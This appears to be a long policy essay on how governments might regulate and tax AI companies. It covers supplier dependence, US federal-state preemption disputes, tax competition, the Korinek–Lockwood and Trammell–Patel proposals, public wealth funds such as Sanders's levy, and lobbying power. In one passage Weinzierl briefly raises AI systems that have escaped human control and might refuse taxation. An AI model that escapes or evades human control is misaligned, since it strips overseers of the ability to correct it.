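Governments buy essential services from companies they are supposed to supervise. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI.

A government department that stores its files with one company cannot easily punish that company by leaving. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Federal departments still continued to use Microsoft's email. Moving so many accounts takes years, and a department would need its old supplier's help throughout the move, including to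 defend against further attacks.

The problem is smaller where a government has a choice of suppliers. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic in 2026 partly because it also had contracts with Anthropic's competitors. Ukraine had less choice when its army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk has said he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to support an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine, in the middle of a war, could hardly have fined or seized a satellite network run from the United States.

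### Washington against the states

In the United States, the federal government and the states are fighting over who may regulate AI. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them demand more. If Congress gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, New York's stricter 72-hour deadline would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling.

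By early December 2026 Congress had done neither. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws.

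The order does not itself invalidate any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). It relies on lawsuits, money and new interpretations of old statutes. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

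Federal pressure still changed some state laws before any court had ruled on the theory. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast reports in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and in May it replaced its AI Act with a milder law based on notices to the public. The administration influenced both outcomes, though it may well have lacked the legal power to impose them.

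Other states held out. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the tech industry's request for a veto. Minnesota banned software that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, and the Justice Department backed it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, but its case rests on free speech, so even a final ruling may not settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws.

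The Justice Department announced on 5 November that a new Super Intelligence Task Force would take over the work of an earlier task force and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Proposals in Congress have come to leave more power with the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal safety framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from the same two sponsors, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident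 reporting. In return, it would have let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill's standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, but Democrats will control both chambers from January. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September not to override state laws at all, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and leave states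 room to govern how people use AI.

The industry reasonably complains about having to follow fifty sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, points to laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data a company would need to carry them out. CCIA's claim that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress barred states from exceeding a federal standard and then failed to update it, neither level of government could respond to a new risk.

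### The race with China

Trump justified his order by citing a race with foreign adversaries. He warned that "China will easily catch us" unless the United States replaced fifty state regimes with one federal standard, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Congress could have the same worry. Suppose a safety rule would delay American developers by three months. Congress might accept the delay if China imposed the same rule, but not if Chinese developers used the three months to catch up. Chinese officials can reason the same way, and both countries may end up with weaker rules than either would choose without the competition.

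This argument applies only to rules that cause significant delay. A developer can publish its safety plan or protect employees who report problems without losing three months. China also regulates its own AI companies. Since 2023, it has required providers of public chatbots to submit to security reviews.

Fear of China can also lead governments to restrain companies more. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Nvidia would lose customers because of the same rivalry that other companies cite when asking for fewer rules at home.

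### Competing for profits

Countries also compete for companies' taxable profits. A government that cuts its tax rate can attract profits from elsewhere, and its neighbours must then cut theirs too or lose revenue. Across the countries tracked by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, the average corporate tax rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s. Ireland valued its low-tax reputation more than the €13 billion in tax it could have collected from Apple, so it spent eight years arguing in court that Apple did not owe the money. In 2024 the EU's highest court ordered Ireland to collect the tax.

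More than 130 countries agreed on a remedy in 2021, a minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and buildings, if a group books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing $100 million itself. If it declines, other countries where the group has its parent company or does business can collect the money instead, so a country has little to gain from undercutting the others.

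In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the second step, because the United States has minimum taxes of its own. The United States had earlier threatened retaliatory taxes on foreign investors. The low-tax country can still collect the $100 million, but it has less reason to, because other countries can no longer collect the money if it doesn't. The exemption matters a great deal for AI because most of the leading developers outside China are American.

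The United States has also used trade pressure to protect its technology companies from foreign taxes. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada had the power to tax the companies, but the United States made the tax too expensive to keep.

### A country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model to estimate how much such a country could lose. The model represents an economy like Britain's that buys its AI from a foreign company, with 2,000 simulated households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. In the model, robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over most office work. The AI company charges more than its service costs to provide and keeps the difference.

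Wossnig assumes that this surplus is a quarter of what AI and office workers together produce, or about 13% of national output. He bases this on research into how far large companies' prices exceed their costs, and acknowledges that AI developers currently lose money. He considers the figure cautious because the surplus could grow as businesses come to depend on AI. But competition from free models could also shrink it to almost nothing.

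The surplus leaves the country as a licence fee. A British firm that pays the fee deducts it from its taxable profit, and the AI company books the income abroad. The model then compares what different taxes would raise once automation has run its course:

| Tax in the model | Revenue, % of output | Foreign-owned share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
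| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax works, but it falls on machines that earn little above their cost and misses the licence fee. The 10% levy raises more, partly because it has a much larger base. Revenue of 3.7% of output at that rate implies a base of 37% of output, nearly three times the surplus, so developers with thin margins would have to pay too. The tax on licence fees is better targeted, but tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below 30%.

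The last two taxes raise the same amount if the AI company moves its servers abroad, because they depend on where the customers are. But when the company can easily book its income in a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. If the company responds to a tax on AI by offering less of it, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level.

The ranking of the taxes holds when Wossnig varies the size of the surplus, but it follows largely from how he defines them, since a robot tax could not apply to a licence fee in any economy. The ownership figures are less secure because they assume that the AI company spends its whole surplus on British assets. If it took the surplus home as goods instead, it would own none of the country's capital in the end, but output would settle roughly a quarter lower.

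### What can actually leave

Exit is therefore a more serious threat for some assets than for others. An investor can sell shares in seconds, or move to Monaco and keep them. Even so, research that Wossnig uses to calibrate his model found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of top wealth-holders by only about 2%. Revenue could fall by much more if the few who left were the richest, which is why billionaires leaving California attract so much attention. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so Americans gain more by moving to another state than by moving abroad.

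A company cannot move a data centre once it is built, so a government can tax it with little risk of losing it. But Wossnig notes that while the building lasts fifteen to thirty years, the most advanced chips inside it become obsolete in two or three, and the company then has to decide whether to put new chips there or somewhere else. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern for mines and oil wells, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Companies can demand generous terms before they build, but governments can demand more afterwards. With AI, this bargaining starts again every few years because the chips have to be replaced.

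Electricity also ties companies to a place, because a developer with a large, working grid connection cannot count on getting another one quickly. But customers can use chips over the internet, so a government that controls where the chips are does not automatically control who uses them. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers rented time on restricted chips in data centres outside China until the US Commerce Department moved against the practice in November 2026.

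Customers are the hardest thing for a company to take with it when it leaves a country, so a large market gives its government leverage. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU in July 2023 because of European rules, then launched it there in December. Canada, with less than a tenth of the EU's population, had less success that year when it told Meta and Google to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta blocked news on its Canadian services and kept its other business there.

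The same threat would be more serious from an AI company whose models ran a country's hospitals and offices, because the country might have no other supplier ready and the company would lose only one of its many markets. A small country can improve its position by setting rules with its neighbours, as EU members do, or by keeping a second supplier in use.

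## How could a government tax or share AI income if wages shrink?

A government that can collect taxes from the owners of AI still has to decide what to tax and how heavily. In a hypothetical country with an output of 100, workers earn 60 in wages and owners earn 40 from capital. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24.

Suppose AI doubles output from 100 to 200 and cuts the labour share to 20%. Wages fall to 40 and capital income rises to 160. At the old tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income, the government collects 12 from wages and 24 from capital, or 36 in total. It has 50% more to spend than before, but its revenue has fallen from 24% of output to 18%. To get back to 24% without changing the wage tax, it has to raise the tax on capital income to 22.5%.

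AI might also replace workers without adding much output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and self-service tills are a common example. If output stays at 100 while the labour share falls to 20%, tax revenue drops to 6 + 12 = 18.

| | At the start | Output doubles | Output does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 | 80 |
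| Revenue at the old tax rates | 24 | 36 | 18 |
| Revenue as % of output | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| Capital tax needed for revenue of 24% of output | 15% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Capital tax needed to keep spending at 24 and make up workers' lost take-home pay | – | 16.25% | 57.5% |

The last row shows that the capital tax needed to restore workers' take-home pay depends heavily on growth. Workers took home 42 after tax at the start. They take home 28 if output doubles and only 14 if it does not. To make up the difference, a government would need a capital tax of about 16% if output doubles, provided public services cost no more than before. Without that growth it would need 57.5%, which is probably more than it could collect from owners who can move their money. Even the lower rates assume that owners pay tax on all their income. If half of that income escaped tax, the 22.5% rate would have to be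 45% to raise the same amount.

If wages shrink, higher taxes on them would not solve the revenue problem. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) derive the most a government can collect from wages as a share of output. This ceiling is *s* / (1 + *es*), where *s* is the labour share and *e* measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. With *e* at 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. Collecting that 18% would require a 91% tax on wages.

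### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. For this stage, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that most countries already have.

Their main reason is how different taxes affect saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 today, or invest it at 5% and spend $105 next year. A consumption tax of 25% applies equally in both years, so waiting still earns 5%. A 20% tax on capital income cuts the return to 4%. Over thirty years, this leaves the saver with 25% less than without the tax. People who expect this may save less, and companies then have less money to invest.

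A consumption tax also applies to existing wealth when people spend it. A 25% tax added to prices takes a fifth of what people spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. The tax is hard on pensioners, who have already paid income tax on the wages they saved and would pay again when they spend their savings.

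American governments collect about a quarter of national output in taxes. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that raising all of that from consumption would require a tax rate of 37.5%. The United States has no value-added tax, so it would be starting from state sales taxes. Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood therefore combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. If the average person spends $40,000 and the tax is 25%, the revenue funds a payment of $10,000 per person. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $5,000 in tax and gains $5,000 overall.

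High tax rates encourage people to avoid taxable purchases. In one of the paper's examples, a tax that makes dishwashers expensive leads some households to wash dishes by hand. AI could make such avoidance harder to control, because a robot can cook and mend clothes at home without any taxable sale.

A more serious problem is that the richest owners spend little of their income. Someone who earns $1 billion a year from AI shares and spends $20 million would pay $5 million under a 25% consumption tax, or 0.5% of income. In theory the government collects the remaining tax later, when the heirs spend the fortune. Until then the owner keeps the shares and the influence they bring over companies and politicians. A consumption tax could work well for funding pensions and still do little to reduce concentrated power.

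### Taxing capital income and wealth

Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes would fail in their second stage. By then, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all the income, and human consumption is a small part of the economy. A government would have to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking too much now leaves less to take later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If people care more about smoothing their consumption over time, and capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, the best rate is about 11%.

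Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, sees less reason to wait for a second stage. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits, regardless of what tax theory recommends. He thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may outweigh the loss of investment. He also asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them. This objection is fair, and it suggests that the harvest model makes most sense for an economy that a few people own, or one in which the machines still obey the law.

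The strongest call for a capital tax comes from the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulation by the rich used to limit itself. A workshop with many hammers and few workers gains little from another hammer, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. With robots to use the hammers, owners' income can grow without limit, and it will grow fastest for those who save the most and have access to the best investments.

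Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push the income Gini to something like 0.95, and higher still if the rich keep saving more than others. They conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to prevent this. The tax would have to be global because countries compete for mobile capital.

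Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that machines may well replace workers more easily than before and that the owners' share of income may rise to 60% or 70%, but objects that the argument jumps from there to the extreme case of a labour share near zero. That would require machines to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital to keep earning enough to attract new savings however much of it already exists. Rapid progress works against this, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and owners have to keep replacing them.

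Albrecht argues that as long as workers still matter to production, taxes on capital will hurt them. He assumes that savers want 3% to 5% a year to postpone spending. If they want 4% and the government takes a fifth of the return, they will finance only projects that earn at least 5% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and the people who work with machines earn less.

Whether workers lose overall depends on how much of their income still comes from wages. Suppose, in the illustrative economy, that raising the capital tax from 15% to 22.5% discourages so much investment that output falls by 5%. At the initial labour share of 60%, workers lose 2.1 in take-home pay and the government gains only 1.65, so workers end up poorer even if they receive all the new revenue. After AI has doubled output and cut the labour share to 20%, the same tax increase costs workers 1.4 and raises 9.6.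 Albrecht could therefore be right about the present and Trammell and Patel about a later economy, and a government would need to notice when the economy had changed from one to the other.

Taxes on capital income also miss gains on assets that owners never sell. An American founder who keeps her shares pays no tax as they rise in value. She can borrow against them to live, and her heirs will owe no income tax on the growth during her lifetime. A yearly wealth tax, related to the proposal California put to its voters in 2026, would reach those gains.

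A wealth tax would also require a valuation every year, and owners would need cash to pay it. A person who owned 1% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion would have $14 billion on paper and owe $280 million a year under a 2% tax, probably without having received any dividend. A federal wealth tax also faces a legal problem, because the Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether a wealth tax is a direct tax.

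### Land and monopoly profit

Economists who disagree about capital taxes mostly favor taxes on rent, meaning any income beyond what it takes to get someone to provide an asset. Land is the usual example, because a tax on the value of a bare plot does not reduce the amount of land, and the owner cannot move it to a country with lower taxes. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce.

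However, land and other natural resources earn too little to replace taxes on wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that these resources account for less than 5% of income. A government that took all of that 5% would still be far short of the 24% in the example. The resources' share of income could rise if data centres and solar farms begin to compete for land, but it has been fairly flat historically.

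Monopoly profit in AI could be a much larger source of revenue. A cash-flow tax is designed to capture some of that profit without discouraging ordinary investment. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect pays half the cost of an investment and receives half the proceeds. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a data centre. It deducts the whole sum at once and saves $50 million in tax, so the project costs it only $50 million. If the data centre brings in $105 million a year later, the government takes half and the developer keeps $52.5 million. That is a 5% return on its own money, the same rate it would have earned without the tax. If the data centre brings in $150 million, the government's half includes a share of the exceptional profit.

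A government that acts as a silent partner must also share the losses. AI developers have been spending far more than they earn, so the Treasury would have had to pay them large refunds. Without refunds, the tax can stop risky projects. If ten start-ups cost $1 billion each, and nine fail completely while one returns $12 billion, investors as a group earn 20%. The winner's $11 billion profit may look like monopoly profit, but it is mostly a reward for taking the risk. If the government takes half of that profit and ignores the losers, investors get back only $6.5 billion of their $10 billion.

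Since July 2025 the American tax code has again let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, as a cash-flow tax would. It usually lets them deduct interest on their debt as well, which a cash-flow tax would not. Korinek and Lockwood note that combining accelerated deductions with interest deductions can push the effective tax on debt-financed investment below zero. The tax system may therefore be subsidising some data centres. Ending one of the two deductions would raise money from AI companies without anyone having to define AI.

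### Tokens, chips and robots

Any tax that singles out AI is hard to define. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether electricity that powers a search engine counts as AI use if developers later train models on the search results. A company facing such a tax would have a reason to say no. Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, but operators can still build their next data centre in a state without one.

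Faivre and Cen favour AI taxes for reasons besides revenue. A tax can make companies pay for harm they cause, such as higher electricity bills for a data centre's neighbours. It can also fund AI regulators, and tax offices already have auditors and the legal right to see a company's books. But if a tax discourages harmful activity, there is less of that activity to tax, so governments cannot count on it to replace revenue from wages.

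A "token tax" is a tax on AI use. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and developers often charge by the token. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final customers, as VAT does. A family would pay the tax on its AI subscription, while an accounting firm could claim it back and would charge VAT on its own services. Customers could avoid the tax by running a free model on their own computer, and developers could avoid it by including AI for free in a larger contract for something else.

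Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save taxes on chips and robots for the second stage, because they make companies build less equipment. Growiec and colleagues come close to the opposite ranking. They reason that once AI can do all mental work, developers can copy the software onto any available hardware, so software becomes plentiful and earns a shrinking share of income. Chips and robots remain scarce, and their owners receive nearly all income. A token tax might reduce inequality for some years and then become irrelevant, while a hardware tax would still reach that income.

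The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Growiec and colleagues examine how each policy would change inequality but deliberately leave open how savers and companies would respond, so their ranking doesn't account for data centres that go unbuilt because of the tax. The ranking also depends on software becoming cheap. If one developer had a far better model than everyone else, it could charge more for it, and taxing only the hardware would miss much of its profit.

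Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by Larsen and others to collect the money before anyone builds the equipment. Countries would agree to cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Because companies would pay in advance, they would find it hard to avoid the charge by hiding income. But the plan needs close international cooperation, and the cap would limit investment by design.

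The case for robot taxes is stronger if they are temporary. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), model workers who chose routine jobs when young and can no longer switch. Taxing robots protects these workers' wages, and the benefit outweighs the lost output while they are still working. Once they retire, the best robot tax is zero, because younger people have chosen other occupations. The zero-tax conclusion would not hold if AI also took over the jobs that young people had moved into.

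South Korea's 2017 measure, often called the world's first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

### Shares instead of cash

A government can also take shares in the companies instead of part of their income. A public wealth fund holds the shares and either pays the returns to citizens or spends them on public services. Under "universal basic capital", each citizen has an equal stake. Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital are the most reliable ways to reduce inequality in a fully automated economy.

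They prefer stakes partly because payments from them grow with the economy. A basic income of $1,000 a month would shrink relative to an economy that doubled every few years, so the law would have to raise it regularly. Owners who paid for it would have good reason to lobby for smaller increases. A person who holds a fixed fraction of the capital would keep up without a new vote every year. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their stakes. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated.

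Korinek and Lockwood point out that shares also work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most work, the shares are likely to be worth far more just when the government needs the money. For this to work, the government has to acquire the shares before their price reflects the change.

The effect on investment depends on how the fund gets its shares. If it buys them at the market price, owners lose nothing, but the government has to find the money. If it takes them through an unexpected one-time levy, the levy cannot discourage investment already made, which in theory makes it an unusually efficient tax. But investors would wonder whether another levy would follow. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of another 50% levy would expect to lose 10% of any new investment, and would demand a higher return to compensate. Korinek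 and Lockwood set such levies aside as impractical for this reason.

Companies could avoid a levy by moving their headquarters abroad before it took effect. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by the retired Berkeley professor Mark Garman to base each company's contribution on its American sales. A company could then avoid the levy only by giving up its American customers.

Voluntary profit-sharing requires no tax. Under a "windfall clause", a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for example if they pass 1% of world output. That is more than $1.1 trillion a year, and no company has ever earned so much. A promise about such a distant event costs little today and barely affects investment, but the company may change its mind as the event gets closer. When OpenAI began to raise private capital in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns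 to 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, before the cap had ever applied, OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company.

### The proposals in Washington

The largest proposed levy is Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax of 50%, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay in their own stock to a public wealth fund. The companies would not have to pay in cash. For example, a company with 100 shares could issue 100 new ones to the fund, so each old share would represent half as much of the company as before. The fund would first pay dividends to all Americans and later help pay for health care, education and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled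 by Sanders* (2026) reported the release of the bill's text on 18 June.

The shares would carry votes, and the government would have equal representation on each company's board. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) explains that the government could use both to block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders argues that the public has a claim on the proceeds because AI companies built their models on the knowledge and creative work of all humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'* quotes him as admitting that a stake is "complicated" when AI is only part of a company's business.

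His office values the fund at $7 trillion, according to the policy blogger Cameron (2026) in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. For half of the companies' stock to be worth that much, the companies must be worth $14 trillion together. This is ten times the valuation OpenAI was seeking, so the levy must reach well beyond the specialist AI developers.

Even a fund of that size would not replace many wages. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, every American would receive about $820. At 3%, Norway's limit for its own fund, the payment would be about $610. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. AI companies pay hardly any dividends today, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. The payments would become a serious income only if the shares became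 many times more valuable, which is the case Sanders has in mind.

Norway turned its oil money into a fund, now worth $2.3 trillion, that holds small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. Sanders's fund would be riskier because it would begin with enormous stakes in one industry, so a collapse in AI shares would hit the fund and the economy together. Reason also worries about political misuse and points to Russia, where Vladimir Putin is draining the national fund to pay for his war in Ukraine. The magazine considers anything that bad unlikely in America but thinks such a large pot of money would tempt officials. It also argues that ordinary Americans already benefit from AI shares through their retirement accounts. Many do, but 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel.

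Kimball (2026) objects in the Washington Examiner article *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have reasons never to let the companies fail. The dividend would extend this conflict of interest to voters. If millions of households depended on it, no president would want to shut down a dangerous model that generated most of the money.

OpenAI has its own proposal for a public wealth fund. Sam Altman described an early version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, and Faivre and Cen note that the company has revived the idea in a policy paper. In the 2021 version, all large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Altman estimated that every adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. If owners handed over 2.5% of their remaining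 shares each year and the fund kept them all, the public would own 22% of the companies after ten years and half after about 27, roughly the share that Sanders's plan would reach a generation earlier.

The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed offering the government is tiny by comparison. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion it would be worth $70 billion. A yearly payout of 4% would come to $2.8 billion, or about $8 per American.

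Senator Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap proposes an AI Horizon Fund. As Faivre and Cen describe it, technology firms would pay into the fund, which would support workers, infrastructure and measures to limit environmental damage. The fund would not own companies, so it would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with public ownership. It could also help people who lose their jobs in the next few years, but the public would not automatically gain if AI profits rose sharply. Unless the contributions are voluntary, Congress would also have to decide who pays and how much, and the economists disagree on both questions.

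President Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, due in 90 days. His administration had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which improves the prospects of these proposals. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and Sanders would have to introduce his again. Faivre and Cen point out that tax laws can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The main obstacle is that Trump could still veto the result, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber.

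Reconciliation would also probably exclude part of Sanders's plan. Senate rules bar provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. A levy in shares might qualify because it raises money, but board seats and the power to block a company's decisions probably would not. If so, Democrats could give the public a share of AI profits without Republican votes, but they would need some Republican votes to give it a say in how the companies behave.

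## How much does business influence what democracies do?

The companies that would pay a levy like Sanders's would be another obstacle to it. They could hire lobbyists, finance candidates or offer jobs to the officials who draft the details. Influence that firms gain through deliberate acts like these is called instrumental power. Firms can also have structural power, which is influence they have without acting. Senators might drop the levy, for example, because they fear that investors would stop building data centres. A ban on political donations would not reduce this kind of power.

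### Lobbies and captured regulators

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few firms often get their way in politics against millions of citizens. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each and save 100 million households $15 each. The households would gain $1.5 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion, so the country would be better off with the rule. But each developer has good reason to spend $10 million on stopping it, while few people would give up an evening for $15. Each household would also get its $15 whether or not it campaigned, so most people would leave the work to others.

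Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson noticed that they usually offer their members an extra benefit, such as a trade union's legal help. People also fight harder when the harm is concentrated. The writers who sued Anthropic knew which of their books the company had copied, and each could expect a payment. An accountant who may lose her job to software in five years doesn't yet know whether she will, or who else will lose theirs.

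In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. In return, politicians get votes and money. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers wanted high limits because they used trucks. States with more trucks on farms tended to allow heavier trucks.

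Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to regulate. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the industry for information, meet hardly anyone else at work and hope for a job there later. From outside, capture can look just like a shortage of expertise, such as the one that led American aviation officials to leave much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. Hiring more engineers can fix a shortage, but it may not fix capture, because the new engineers may be captured too.

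Governments can also undo capture. For forty years the US Civil Aeronautics Board set air fares and let no new major airline into the market. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out those powers, although most of the large airlines objected.

Stigler's theory gives reason to look closely at what AI companies ask for. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both called for federal rules. Their companies could easily afford a licence that required expensive audits, but some start-ups could not and would be kept out of the market. The FRONTIER Act, however, covers only developers that train the largest models, so it would spare most start-ups. A company may also want a rule because it fears that less careful competitors will undercut it. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of capture. The industry also wants federal law to override stricter state laws, which fits the theory better.

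### When investors hold back

A government can order a baker to clean her kitchen but not to open a second shop. The political scientist Charles Lindblom based his essay *The Market as Prison* (1982) on this difference. Market economies leave most decisions about investment and hiring to private owners, so governments have to make investing and hiring attractive. If a reform makes business less profitable, owners invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Owners don't have to plan this together, because each looks only at her own prospects. Officials who expect this result avoid the reform.

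The sociologist Fred Block had asked a related question in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). If business owners do not run the government, why does it look after their interests? Block thought most owners understand their own firms and have no common plan for society. But politicians and senior officials need a healthy economy for tax revenue and re-election, so they pay close attention to business confidence. They have more freedom in a war, when the government directs much of the economy, and in a depression, when owners cannot threaten to withdraw investment that has already stopped.

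Structural power is hard to measure. If a finance minister drops an idea before mentioning it to anyone, there is no vote to count and no lobbying record to search. She may also have dropped it because she thought it was bad policy, rather than because she feared losing investment. That fear clearly has limits, since every rich democracy taxes profits and restricts pollution.

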